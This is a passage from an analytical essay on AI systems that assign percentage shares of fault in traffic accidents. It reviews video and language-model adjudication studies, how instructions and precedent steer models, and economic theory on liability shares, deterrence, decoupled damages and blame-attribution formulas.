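AITP matched the annotators' category for 72 percent of the accident videos, compared with 19 percent for the general model it is built on. Much of that gap arose because general models often failed to detect an accident at all, not because they judged fault differently. AITP made the opposite error in about 19 percent of the videos without an accident, assigning responsibility for one that hadn't happened. Adding the traffic regulations raised its accuracy on accident videos by only half a percentage point, so the way it assigns responsibility probably comes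 mostly from its training.

*Traffic Accident Liability Determination* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares the value of statutes and past cases more directly. Its system, TrafficRAG, turns a video into a written description, searches 265 traffic provisions and 671 past cases for relevant ones, and has a language model write a report that divides liability by percentage. The table shows the average gap between TrafficRAG's percentages and those in the reference reports, and how many of the relevant provisions it cited.

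| Material the system could use | Average error in the percentages | Relevant provisions cited |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 31.81 points | 45.42% |
| Statutes only | 23.58 points | 74.88% |
| Past cases only | 15.69 points | 62.73% |
| Both | 10.36 points | 82.11% |
| Both, favouring provisions and cases that agree | 5.48 points | 84.79% |

Past cases alone halved the error, while statutes alone reduced it by about a quarter. This would fit if Chinese traffic law, like the British and American law described earlier, is more specific about who was at fault than about how to turn fault into a number. TrafficRAG takes its percentages largely from precedent, so it also adopts the criterion of whoever decided those cases. It is less clear whose criterion it was scored against, because Li and colleagues describe annotators completing the reference reports but also call these reports "official liability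 reports".

An unnamed language model, not a person, set the responsibility labels in Tamura and Shin's *Responsibility Distribution Estimation in Ego-View Accident Videos with Multimodal Large Language Models* (July 2026). It divided responsibility into whole percentages that added up to 100, based on eight frames from each dashcam video and the accompanying notes. Tamura and Shin then trained a small model to reproduce these labels. On new videos, the small model matched the exact percentage in 79.1 percent of cases, while GPT-5, which had no such training, did so in 38.5 percent. The published results all fit a test set of 91 videos, which would mean 72 exact matches for the small model and 35 for GPT-5.

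The two models were much closer on less exact measures. The small model came within ten points of the label in 90.1 percent of cases and GPT-5 in 79.1 percent. The small model identified the party mainly responsible in 96.7 percent of cases and GPT-5 in 89.0 percent. Most of the small model's advantage therefore comes from matching the label's exact number, which Tamura and Shin attribute to training that anchored it to the percentages in its data. It has learned the labelling model's patterns, perhaps including frequent use of certain round numbers, so matching the labels more exactly doesn't make its percentages more correct than GPT-5's.

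The meaning of "responsibility" in the model-generated labels is also unclear. The other party could be labelled "environment", and the environment's share can only be causal, because an icy road can't be careless. The notes given to the labelling model included suggestions for preventing the accident, so prevention may have influenced the labels too. Tamura and Shin acknowledge that their labels don't account for local law and can't reliably separate causal contribution from legal responsibility. They warn against using the model for legal or insurance decisions.

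In the van case, any of these video models would probably miss the operator. A dashcam might show the speed and the unlit bicycle, but not the delivery schedule. AITP has labels for pedestrians, bikes, trucks and trams, but not for companies. Tamura and Shin's percentages mainly cover the filming vehicle and one other party. A model like theirs would divide the full 100 percent between the driver and the cyclist, even though the operator's precaution would have avoided the largest expected loss. Better instructions couldn't fix this under either criterion, because the model would still have no information about the schedule.

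### Language models as judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy for the defendant did not. The judges were influenced by sympathy and not by precedent. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make GPT-4o act more like a judge, but none worked.

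They followed this with *Silicon Formalism*, the experiment described earlier in which GPT-5 made no errors and human judges made many. The answers of the 61 US federal judges came from Spamann and Klerman's experiment in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2023), which used a case about a passenger injured while a friend was giving them a lift. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* explains that versions of the case differed in where the crash happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a firm rule or a flexible standard. Posner and Saran count every departure from the law as an error but accept that a judge applying a flexible standard may be using discretion the law allows.

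A perfect score here reveals little about how a model would assign percentages of fault. The researchers could define a correct answer to which state's law applied, but in Lord Reed's view an apportionment of fault has no correct answer.

In a lecture in April 2026, Posner argued that language models learn the "official story" of the law, meaning the reasoning judges publish, but not what actually moves judges. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* also reports his warning that the reasons a model gives may not be the ones behind its decision. An auditor therefore can't establish which criterion a system applies just by asking it.

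Instructions can greatly change how AI systems decide cases. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) ran six experiments on short invented cases, with about 50,000 decisions in all. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced the legal rule against the justice of the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded legal rules when told to decide by justice. They were somewhat less rigid when asked to predict a judge's decision instead of making one.

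Katz and Zamir also found that showing the models precedents had little effect, which seems to conflict with the results for GPT-4o in the war crimes case and for TrafficRAG. This may be because precedents matter most when the instructions leave the answer open, such as when a model has to choose a percentage.

If these findings carry over to shares of fault, a single phrase in the instructions could determine which criterion a model applies. A judge might see no difference between an instruction to apply the British Act's "just and equitable" test and one to reach a just result, but a language model might give the cyclist different percentages under each. Katz and Zamir did not test this, and their models date from 2024 and 2025, so a buyer has reason to try both instructions on the version for sale. A model might follow an instruction to deter future accidents just as rigidly, even if it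 could only guess which percentages would deter them.

A model's accuracy score also depends on whose criterion defines the correct answer. Polymarket is an exchange where people bet on real-world events, and when they dispute an outcome, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, tested five language models on 259 of these disputes. The best model agreed with the vote in 89.58 percent of cases and the worst in 71.43 percent. The models could search the web, so they may have used later reports despite instructions to use only information from before the vote.

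Wen and colleagues hoped that language models could reduce bias in the voting but measured success by agreement with the votes. In one dispute, the token holders decided that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had not worn a suit to a NATO summit, and many traders objected. A model that disagreed with the vote would have lost a point even if the traders were right. The same problem affects any system validated against past fault ratios, because its score falls whenever it corrects an error in those ratios.

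### Testing a system's behaviour

A useful behavioural test needs a case in which the criteria give different answers. Rizner describes one in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*. He and a colleague asked five AI systems whether a party should break a contract if it could make more from another deal and fully compensate the other side. On an economic view it should, since one party gains and the other is no worse off. People who regard a contract as a moral promise may disagree.

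Across 158,388 decisions, the advice depended on the model. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.3 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9 percent of the time. Every model correctly calculated the price at which breach became profitable, so arithmetic doesn't explain the difference. Telling the models to act as the client's attorney raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate by 24.4 percentage points and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21. A model's advice can therefore follow one criterion even when its instructions don't specify any, and a vendor who replaces the model may change the criterion without meaning to. Rizner recommends disclosing the model and the prompts, and suggests that parties who expect AI to help decide their disputes name the model in the contract.

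A similar test uses two versions of the van case. In one, the adjudicator publishes its verdict and every delivery company reads it. In the other, the verdict is confidential. The parties behaved identically in both, so a system using the desert criterion should assign the same shares of blame. A system using the deterrence criterion might assign different shares, because a confidential verdict can influence only the people who receive it.

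Another pair of cases could differ only in a message showing that the driver had joked about speeding before setting off. If the risk, the burden of slowing down and the driver's likely response to a verdict stay the same, a desert-based system has a reason to raise the driver's share of the blame, but a deterrence-based system does not. The auditor should also change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the van, and run every version many times to see how much the percentages vary by chance. If neither the publicity nor the joke makes a difference, the system may be matching the type of accident to a usual percentage, as a fault chart does.

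Some models may follow neither criterion closely. *Outraged AI* (2025) compared 4,068 language-model agents with 1,159 adults in a game where an observer could pay to punish somebody for treating someone else unfairly. The adults weighed the unfairness against the cost of punishing. The models punished in an almost all-or-nothing way and were less sensitive to the cost. Asking them to report an emotion made them punish more. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, behaved more like the adults than GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 did.

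Desert requires a response in proportion to the wrong, and deterrence requires attention to costs, so all-or-nothing punishment suits neither. However, the cost in this game fell on the punisher, whereas the costs that matter most for deterrence are those of precautions. The agents also decided whether to punish one person, not how to divide a loss, and the models are now old. To test a current system for the same tendency, an auditor can raise the van's speed a little at a time and check whether the driver's share rises gradually or jumps.

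### Whether any system aims at later conduct

Nobody appears to have published a system that sets shares of fault according to their effect on later behaviour. Existing systems reproduce whichever criterion their rules, labels or instructions contain. KB Insurance's tool follows guidelines, the AI Arbitrator draws on past awards, and the research models imitate their annotators' judgements or earlier cases. The resulting percentages may still deter careless driving, as ordinary verdicts may, but the developers didn't adjust them for that purpose.

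The data these developers used would not have let them assign blame by deterrent effect. To do that, they would need to know how drivers and operators behaved after the verdict. Many of AITP's clips last five seconds, and an arbitration award does not record the parties' later behavior. AITP does produce advice on avoiding similar accidents, but Zhou and Zhang scored that advice against reference answers, not by whether it would prevent a crash.

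The closest experiment is in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), which studied penalties for AI agents in a simulated society. Most agents that received a sanction committed another crime, typically within about an hour of game time. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Anchor was instructed in its profile to create conflict, so the result may reflect that instruction more than the effect of sanctions in general. If an AI agent had been driving the van, assigning it a share of the fault might have changed nothing, but assigning a share to the company operating it could have given the company a reason to rewrite the agent's instructions.

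## Setting shares to prevent future accidents

A system that set percentages to influence future behavior would need to work out how large a share gives each party enough reason to take its precaution. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s. Their central result is that the exact percentages hardly matter unless the adjudicator ignores carelessness or often misjudges who was careless, in which case they matter a great deal.

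### When a precaution is worth its cost

The economic test for carelessness comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 a tug's crew refastened a row of barges in New York Harbor, and the row soon broke adrift. One barge, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, and the tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge. Two tugs with pumps could have kept the *Anna C* afloat, but its attendant had been away for 21 hours, so nobody noticed the leak and the barge sank.

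In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a barge's owner sought compensation, and the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner had also been careless. He compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of an accident, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if B < PL. Hand counted the attendant's freedom as part of the burden, writing that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison", but decided that someone should have been aboard during working hours. The owner bore a third of the loss and could recover a third from each of two other companies. Because the loss was split equally, the formula determined whether the owner was at fault but not the size of its share.

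Feldman and Kim argue in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered* that Hand's test differs somewhat from the one economists now use, which compares a precaution's cost with the loss it would prevent. In the van case, where the full expected loss is 3,000 a year, a literal reading of B < PL would require the driver to take a precaution costing 2,000 even if it prevented only 500 of that loss, while the modern test would not.

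Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic analysis of accidents, argued that in some situations the party that can prevent a loss most cheaply should pay for it. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* traces this idea to his book *The Costs of Accidents*. Calabresi and Hirschoff later proposed a test for strict liability (liability without fault), under which the liable party is the one that was best placed to weigh the cost of the accident against the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. An adjudicator using this test would not have to decide whether anyone had been careless.

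Shavell points out that the idea of a cheapest avoider assumes that either party could have prevented the accident alone. Nobody in the van case could have done so. The operator prevents the most expected loss per unit spent, at 5 units, compared with 4 for the cyclist and 1.67 for the driver. If the operator had to pay for every crash, it would slow the schedule, but the driver would keep speeding and the cyclist would not buy a spare light. Precautions and crashes would then cost a total of 2,200 a year, compared with 1,850 if all three took precautions.

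### Fixed shares

Suppose an adjudicator divides every such loss in fixed percentages, whatever the parties did. A party that cares only about its own costs takes its precaution if the precaution costs less than the party's share of the expected loss it prevents. Slowing down costs the driver 300 a year and prevents 500 of expected loss. A driver with a 50 percent share would save only 250 of that loss, and so would keep speeding. Slowing down saves the driver money only if the driver's share is above 60 percent.

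| Party | Cost of precaution | Expected loss avoided | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 300 | 500 | 60% |
| Cyclist | 50 | 200 | 25% |
| Operator | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
| All three | 550 | 1,700 | 105% |

All three precautions are worth taking, but no fixed division of 100 percent of the blame gives every party enough reason to take its own, so the adjudicator has to accept that one party will not take its precaution.

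| Precautions taken | Total share needed | Yearly cost of precautions and crashes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3,000 |
| Driver and cyclist | 85% | 2,650 |
| Cyclist and operator | 45% | 2,050 |
| Driver and operator | 80% | 2,000 |
| All three | 105% | 1,850 |

The best division leaves the cyclist without enough incentive to buy a light, for example by assigning 65 percent of the blame to the driver, 25 percent to the operator and 10 percent to the cyclist. The light would cost the cyclist 50 a year and prevent 200 in expected losses, so this division forgoes a net gain of 150 a year.

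These percentages would look strange as a statement of blame. The driver gets the largest share because slowing down is a large burden for the risk it removes, so the driver needs the strongest incentive. The operator's schedule adds twice as much risk as the driver's speed, yet the operator gets less than half the driver's share because slowing the schedule removes much more risk for the burden it imposes.

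The total of 105 percent depends on the invented figures. If slowing down cost 270, the driver would need only a 54 percent share and the total would be 99 percent, so a fixed division would work. The conflict becomes unavoidable when parties can adjust their care gradually. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies the equivalent problem for a team that shares what it produces when nobody can observe how hard each member worked, and shows that no way of dividing the whole product leads every member to make the most efficient effort.

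*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the full proof. Efficiency requires each member to keep working until the burden of a little more effort equals what it adds to the product. Members who receive only part of what they add will stop sooner, so each would need to receive all of it. This is impossible if there is more than one member and the shares sum to 100 percent.

That argument covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly with output. But if the team shares out everything it produces, a rule that cuts everybody's pay sharply after a small shortfall fails too. Nobody can tell from a shortfall who slacked, so the rule would have to cut each member's pay by enough to deter that member. With three members, the cuts would have to total at least three times what the member with the least to gain could save by slacking. For a small shortfall, that saving is roughly as large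 as the shortfall itself, so the cuts would have to total at least roughly three times the shortfall, but total pay can fall only by the shortfall.

The same reasoning applies to sharing a loss. If the driver could choose any speed, the last worthwhile reduction in speed would prevent harm only slightly greater than the burden of slowing down, so the driver would make it only if they had to bear almost the entire loss. If three parties were in this position, each would have to bear nearly 100 percent of the loss.

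Shavell reaches the same conclusion about several injurers who act independently, but finds that injurers who act together behave efficiently. In the van case, suppose the operator employed the driver and could control the van's speed. A single 70 percent share would make both their precautions worthwhile, leaving 30 percent for the cyclist, who needs 25 percent for precaution to be worthwhile. An adjudicator that treats a company and its driver as separate parties may therefore create an avoidable conflict.

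### Adding a standard of care

Holmström's result assumes that the shares can't depend on what each party did. *Sharing Responsibility Instead of Allocating Blame* (Friedman, 2018) explains that a finding of fault removes that assumption because it distinguishes one party's contribution from another's.

Suppose the adjudicator now compares each party's conduct with a correctly set standard of care, and only careless parties share the loss. If nobody takes precautions, the expected loss is 3,000 a year, so a driver with a 10 percent share expects to pay 300. The driver can avoid that whole payment by slowing down, so any share above 10 percent makes slowing down worthwhile. The cyclist needs a share of about 2 percent to make taking precautions worthwhile, and the operator needs about 7 percent.

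These shares are much lower than before because a party now gains more by taking a precaution. Slowing down only made the driver a little less likely to have to pay under fixed shares, but it removes the driver's liability altogether under a standard of care.

A party has even more reason to take care when the others already do. If only the driver is careless, the driver bears the whole expected loss of 1,800 and can avoid bearing it by spending 300. If everybody is careful, nobody owes the cyclist anything, so the cyclist bears the remaining expected loss of 1,300. The spare light is still worth buying, because without it the expected loss would be 1,500.

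Shavell proves the general result for one injurer and one victim. Let *x*\* and *y*\* be the levels of spending on care that minimise the total cost *x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*)*h*, and suppose the court sets the injurer's standard at *x*\*. Injurers gain nothing by spending more, since *x*\* already frees them from liability. If they spend less, they expect to pay *x* + *p*(*x*, *y*\*)*h*. This is more than *x*\*, because the sum is lowest at *x* = *x*\*, where it equals *x*\* plus some expected harm. Injurers therefore spend exactly *x*\*. Victims then expect to bear their own losses, so they minimise *y* + *p*(*x*\*, *y*)*h* by spending *y*\*.

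Comparative negligence gives the same result. It differs from simple negligence only when both parties are careless, and neither party expects that to happen, so Shavell calls the difference "moot".

The van example shows that even a badly chosen split eventually leads everybody to take care. Suppose that when all three parties are careless, an adjudicator assigns 94 percent to the operator, 5 percent to the driver and 1 percent to the cyclist. Only the operator has enough reason to change, so it slows the schedule. The driver and the cyclist then bear the whole loss between them. If the adjudicator keeps their five-to-one ratio, their shares become about 83 and 17 percent, which is more than either needs to start taking care.

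If these conditions held in practice, an automated adjudicator would have almost no blame to assign. In Shavell's basic model, everybody meets the standard, so courts never find anyone negligent. Friedman observes that real courts have denied people compensation because of their own negligence, which would never happen if the ideal model were accurate. People misjudge the law, have lapses of attention, or decide that being late for a meeting is worse than the risk of liability.

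A correct standard also doesn't control how often people drive or cycle. Even if everyone is careful, the chance of a crash is still 1.3 percent a year. A careful operator pays nothing for that risk, so it has no reason to count it when deciding whether to put another van on the road. Shavell (1980) proved in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that no liability rule based only on care and losses can correct this for both sides. The injurer would have to bear all the accident losses to choose the right amount of driving, and the victim would also have to bear them all to choose the right amount of cycling or walking. Courts could in theory set a standard for how much each person drives, but Shavell doubts that they could work out the right number of miles.

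### When the split matters again

An adjudicator that sometimes misjudges fault weakens the incentive to be careful, because it lets some careless parties off and charges some careful ones. Suppose it is right about the driver's carelessness 80 percent of the time, and the other parties are careless. A speeding driver expects to pay 80 percent of a share of 3,000. A driver who slows down still expects to pay 20 percent of a share of 2,500. Slowing down therefore reduces the driver's expected payment by 1,900 times the share, which exceeds the 300 cost of slowing down only if the share is above 16 percent.

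| How often the adjudicator is right about fault | Share the driver needs | Share the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 10% | 7% |
| 80 percent of the time | 16% | 10% |
| 60 percent of the time | 38% | 20% |
| 50 percent of the time | 120% | 40% |

At 50 percent accuracy, the adjudicator does no better than chance, and no share would persuade the driver to slow down. Someone building a system for deterrence should therefore improve its findings about who was careless before refining its percentages. An auditor should also measure errors about fault separately from errors in the split, because a single accuracy score could hide errors about fault, which are more harmful.

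Small errors can have the opposite effect. Shavell shows that when courts measure care a little inaccurately, people may take more care than the standard requires to leave themselves a margin. For example, a driver might go 25 miles an hour where 30 would be reasonable.

The standard itself can also be wrong. If it is too low, people meet it and do no more, so an adjudicator that accepted the operator's original schedule would lose a precaution worth a net 800 a year. If it is too high, people usually still meet it if that costs less than the liability. Suppose the adjudicator also required a second crew member, who cost 900 a year and prevented only 400 of expected loss. If everybody else were careful, an operator with a slower schedule but no second crew member would expect to pay 1,300 in liability, so it would hire one and waste 500. If the second crew member cost more than 1,300, the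 operator would accept the liability instead, but it would still slow the schedule because that would save it money.

The way a rule divides the loss matters when a standard of care is wrong. *Relative Fault and Efficient Negligence* considers a case in which the injurer's standard is correct but the victim's is too high. Simple negligence still leads both to take the right care, because the injurer avoids liability by being careful and the victim, who then bears the whole loss, takes every worthwhile precaution. Comparative negligence might do worse, partly because a careless injurer can pass some of the loss to a victim whom the court also considers negligent. *Incentives to Take Care Under Contributory and Comparative Fault* finds that the division also matters when care by one party makes care by the other much more valuable. If each party can harm the other, comparative negligence then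 gives stronger incentives for care, but only where the extra care isn't worth its cost.

Parties who can't pay are a further problem, because nobody can lose more than they have. An uninsured driver with 20,000 in savings who is the only careless party has a 1.8 percent chance each year of losing those savings. That is an expected cost of 360, so the driver would spend 300 on slowing down. A driver with 10,000 would not, because the expected cost is only 180. Raising the second driver's share would make no difference. Under fixed shares, even the first driver would keep speeding, because slowing down would reduce the expected cost by only 100.

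Shavell suggests making a wealthier party liable if it has some control over the poorer one, as an operator may have over a driver. Governments can also require liability insurance. This works best if insurers can observe how careful people are and adjust premiums to match, because otherwise insurance can further weaken the incentive to take care.

Friedman proposes a way to divide losses without setting a standard of care. The adjudicator starts from an even split and adjusts it by how much each party's conduct raised the chance of an accident. In Friedman's example, a driver doubles the risk to a careful pedestrian by talking on a phone, so the pedestrian's share falls from 50 to 25 percent and the driver's rises to 75.

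Suppose the phone raised the chance of an accident from 1 to 2 percent and the loss was 100,000. The driver's expected bill rises from 500 to 1,500, so the driver pays for all the added harm, and the pedestrian's expected loss stays at 500. Shares that sum to 100 percent can therefore still give good incentives if they respond to conduct in the right way. But the adjudicator would have to estimate how much each action changed the risk compared with the safest practicable behaviour. Friedman argues that the incentives would remain nearly efficient even with imperfect information. Other formulas for dividing blame use similar estimates.

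### Charging more than the loss

Damages can also deter too little because many injurers are never held liable. The victim may not know who caused the harm or may not think a lawsuit is worthwhile. *Deterrence and Damages* describes the usual solution, the multiplier principle, which sets damages at the harm divided by the probability of punishment. If only one careless party in four has to pay, the damages should be four times the harm.

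Suppose all three parties in the van case are careless and the driver's share is 20 percent. A driver who is certain to be held liable expects to pay 600 a year, which is enough to justify slowing down. If the chance of being held liable is only one in four, the expected payment falls to 150 a year, and the driver keeps speeding. Raising the driver's payment for a crash from 20,000 to 80,000 restores the expected payment to 600.

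In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that deterrence ordinarily justifies extra damages only when an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. On this view, the adjudicator could multiply the damages owed by an operator that often hid its delivery schedules, but not those owed by an operator whose schedules investigators always examined, even if the second operator's conduct was more shocking.

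The multiplier is hard to calculate from past disputes because accidents that never led to a claim are missing from the records. The chance of being held liable also tends to fall as people behave better, so an average multiplier for all drivers creates different incentives from one calculated for each driver.

American law can limit the multiplier too. According to *Punitive Damages by Numbers*, the Supreme Court's decision in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* capped punitive damages in maritime cases at the amount of the compensation. A defendant then pays at most twice the harm, which is enough to deter only if at least half of those who should pay are held liable. *Punitive Damages by Numbers* argues that this limit has no sound scientific basis.

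If the extra money went to the cyclist, the cyclist would have less reason to take care. A state can avoid this by decoupling liability, which means the injurer pays one amount and the victim receives another. This also solves the problem of the 105 percent. On a loss of 100,000, an adjudicator using fixed shares could charge the driver 65,000 and the operator 25,000, and give the cyclist 70,000. The cyclist would bear the remaining 30,000, and the state would keep 20,000. The parties' burdens would add up to 120 percent of the loss, and all three precautions would be worth taking.

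Holmstrom recommends the same kind of solution for teams, in which an outsider runs a scheme that pays out less than the team produces. Shavell describes a more extreme version for accidents. If injurers pay the state for the harm they cause and victims bear their own losses, both sides choose the right amounts of care and activity. But the cyclist would receive nothing, however badly the driver had behaved, and would have to rely on insurance.

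*Decoupling Liability* (Polinsky and Che, 1991) argues that decoupling can also reduce the cost of lawsuits. Suppose injurers pay 100,000, victims receive the same amount, and 80 percent of victims sue. Ignoring legal fees, an injurer expects to pay 80,000 after an accident. The state could double the payment to 200,000 and lower the award until only 40 percent of victims sue. Injurers would still expect to pay 80,000 and would take the same care, but there would be half as many lawsuits. The same argument works at any level of payment, so Polinsky and Che conclude that defendants should pay as much as possible, up to a limit set by wealth or fairness.

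The best award to the victim may be smaller or larger than the defendant's payment. For minor harms the award should be low, because a lawsuit costs more than the deterrence is worth. For severe harms it may need to exceed the payment, with the government making up the difference, though that could encourage people to invent accidents. When Polinsky and Che wrote, some states already gave plaintiffs only part of the punitive damages that defendants paid: 67 percent in Colorado, 40 percent in Florida and, in some circumstances, 25 percent in Iowa.

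*Should Plaintiffs Win What Defendants Lose?* (Choi and Sanchirico, 2002) disputes the case for low awards to plaintiffs and high payments by defendants by considering how much effort the parties put into litigation. A defendant facing a bill of 200,000 has reason to spend more on lawyers than one facing 100,000, so each lawsuit may cost more even if fewer are filed.

An automated adjudicator could recommend decoupled payments, but it would need a law or an agency to collect the state's part. The parties could also settle and split the state's part between themselves. In the van case, the driver and the operator would together owe 90,000, and the cyclist would receive 70,000. If they settled for 80,000, each side would be 10,000 better off and the state would get nothing. The cyclist would then bear only 20 percent of the loss, too little to justify buying the spare light. Polinsky and Che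 suggest also decoupling settlements where courts can monitor them, as they often do in class actions.

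## Formulas for dividing blame, and what they cannot do together

An adjudicator with a model of how an accident happened can calculate shares of fault by formula. The model has to predict the expected loss for any combination of conduct, including combinations that never occurred, such as a slow van meeting a cyclist with no light. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares five formulas that draw on cooperative game theory, the mathematics of dividing gains and costs within a group. It also proves that no single formula can combine four properties that an adjudicator would probably want.

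The formulas come from work on teams, human or artificial, whose members make a series of decisions and share one measure of success. The parties to an accident have separate interests, but the formulas still work if the measure is the total expected loss.

### Five formulas

All five formulas start from a group's avoidable loss, written Δ(*S*) for any group of parties *S*. This is the amount by which the expected loss would have fallen if the group's members had behaved as well as possible and everyone else had behaved as they did. In the van case, it is 500 a year for the driver, 1,500 for the driver and operator together, and 1,700 for all three parties.

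**Marginal contribution** blames each party for its own avoidable loss, Δ(*i*), and ignores what the parties could have done together.

**The Shapley value** comes from a 1953 method for sharing the gains from cooperation. If the parties' conduct is corrected one at a time, a party's blame is the improvement when its turn comes, averaged over every possible order. With *n* parties, this is the sum of *w*(*S*) × [Δ(*S* and *i*) − Δ(*S*)] over every group *S* that leaves out party *i*, where Δ(*S*) is the improvement from correcting the conduct of everyone in *S*. The weight *w*(*S*) is *s*!(*n* − *s* − 1)!/*n*!, where *s* is the number of parties in *S*.

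**The Banzhaf index** is the same sum, but every group has the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

**Max-efficient rationality** maximises the total of the parties' blame scores while keeping the sum of the scores within each group *S* at or below that group's avoidable loss, Δ(*S*). More than one set of scores can reach this maximum.

**Average participation** is Triantafyllou and colleagues' own formula. It leaves out any party whose conduct made no difference to any group. It then splits each group's Δ(*S*) equally among its remaining members and averages the results over all 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups.

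Two cases show how much the formulas differ. In the first, either of two neighbours could have stopped a fire with a phone call. In the second, a flood came through a heavy gate that the two neighbours could have shut only by pushing together. In each case, neither neighbour acted, and the loss was 100.

| Formula | Either could have prevented the loss alone | Both had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 100 each | 0 each |
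| Shapley value | 50 each | 50 each |
| Banzhaf index | 50 each | 50 each |
| Max-efficient rationality | 100 in total, split in any way | 0 each |
| Average participation | 50 each | 17 each |

Marginal contribution assigns 200 percent of the fire loss and none of the flood loss. The Banzhaf index matches the Shapley value when there are two parties, but with more, its shares may not add up to the whole loss. If shutting the gate took any two of the three neighbours, the index assigns each of them 50 percent of the loss, or 150 percent in total.

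### The formulas in the van case

Because the effects of the three precautions are additive, four of the formulas give the same scores: 500 for the driver, 200 for the cyclist and 1,000 for the operator, or 29, 12 and 59 percent of the blame. Average participation gives 32, 25 and 43 percent because it splits each group's avoidable loss equally. Before rescaling, its score for the cyclist is 245 a year, although a spare light would have prevented only 200.

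These scores leave out the cost of the precautions. Subtracting it changes the Shapley shares to 17, 13 and 70 percent. The driver's share falls because slowing down costs a lot relative to the risk it removes.

If an adjudicator fixed the shares at 29 percent for the driver, 12 for the cyclist and 59 for the operator in every such crash, whatever they did, only the operator would change its conduct. Taking a precaution is worthwhile for the driver only at a share of at least 60 percent, for the cyclist at 25 and for the operator at 20. If the adjudicator recalculates the shares after each crash, a driver who has already slowed down has no avoidable loss left and gets no blame. The formula then acts as a standard of care and makes all three precautions worthwhile. A developer who ran the formula once and published the results as a fault chart would remove that incentive for the driver and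 cyclist. Frequent mistakes about who was careless would weaken it too, because 29 percent might then be too little to make the driver slow down.

### Properties an adjudicator might want

| Property | Requirement | Formulas that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Total blame is never more than the avoidable loss of all the parties together | Shapley value, max-efficient rationality, average participation |
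| Efficiency | Total blame equals that avoidable loss | Shapley value |
| Symmetry | Parties whose conduct made the same difference to every group get the same blame | All except max-efficient rationality |
| Invariance | A party whose conduct made no difference to any group gets no blame | All five |
| Performance monotonicity | A party never gets more blame for acting better, the others' conduct being fixed | Marginal contribution |

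Efficiency here means fully allocating the avoidable part of the loss, not avoiding waste. Dividing each score by the total gives shares that sum to 100 percent.

The case for the Shapley value is strong if all the blame must be allocated. In 1985 Peyton Young proved that it is the only formula with efficiency, symmetry and contribution monotonicity. Contribution monotonicity means that a party's blame depends only on how much difference its conduct makes to each group, and never falls when those differences grow. An adjudicator that insists on all three properties must therefore use the Shapley value and accept that it lacks performance monotonicity.

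### Why no formula has all of them

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no formula for dividing blame always satisfies efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. Their proof uses two parties with three possible actions each, and rewards of 0, 0.9 and 2.

The same numbers fit a case in which two tenants share a cellar with a leaking pipe. If both ignore the leak, the damage will be 100,000. Either tenant could prevent all of it by closing the main valve. Either could instead limit it to 55,000 by setting up a pump and locking the cellar, but the lock would keep the other tenant from reaching the valve.

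1. Both tenants ignore the leak. Each could have prevented the whole loss, so symmetry requires equal blame. Efficiency requires the blame to total 100,000, so each gets 50,000.
2. Now suppose the first tenant sets up the pump and the second still does nothing. The damage falls to 55,000. Nothing the second tenant could have done would have changed that, so invariance requires the second tenant's blame to be zero.
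3. Efficiency then puts all 55,000 on the first tenant.

The first tenant has reduced the damage by 45,000 but gets 5,000 more blame, which performance monotonicity forbids. The tenant's share of the fault rises from 50 to 100 percent. The proof does not depend on the tenant locking the door, which may seem to deserve the extra blame. Any half measure that makes the other party's better measure useless has the same effect.

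Giving up symmetry would not resolve the conflict. Either tenant could be the one with the pump, so performance monotonicity requires that each be assigned at least 55,000 when both do nothing. Those shares add up to at least 110,000, which is more than the damage.

Dropping any one of the other properties does remove the contradiction. Marginal contribution violates efficiency, and the Shapley value violates performance monotonicity. Splitting the avoidable loss equally among everyone violates invariance, so bystanders receive blame. Rescaling marginal contributions to total 100 percent does not solve the problem, because the first tenant's share would still rise from 50 to 100 percent.

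Average participation is a compromise. It gives the first tenant 50,000 when both do nothing and about 36,700 after the pump, but it then assigns a third of the remaining damage to no one. Its guarantee is also weaker than performance monotonicity, since it covers only improvements that don't change which parties can make a difference.

If everybody does as well as possible, there is no avoidable loss to divide, and a tenant who closes the valve still escapes all blame. The bad incentive in the theorem affects people choosing between a half measure and nothing, perhaps because the full precaution is harder for them than the model assumes. It disappears when the effects of precautions are additive, as in the van case, where the Shapley value and marginal contribution agree. A buyer should therefore test a formula on accidents in which one party's precaution changes what another's can achieve.

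### Two simulations

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested performance monotonicity in a simulated grid of 64 squares. One agent steered a figure towards a goal, past squares that carried penalties. A second agent could override the first for a small penalty. It planned its interventions using a model of the first agent, and the researchers varied the model's accuracy.

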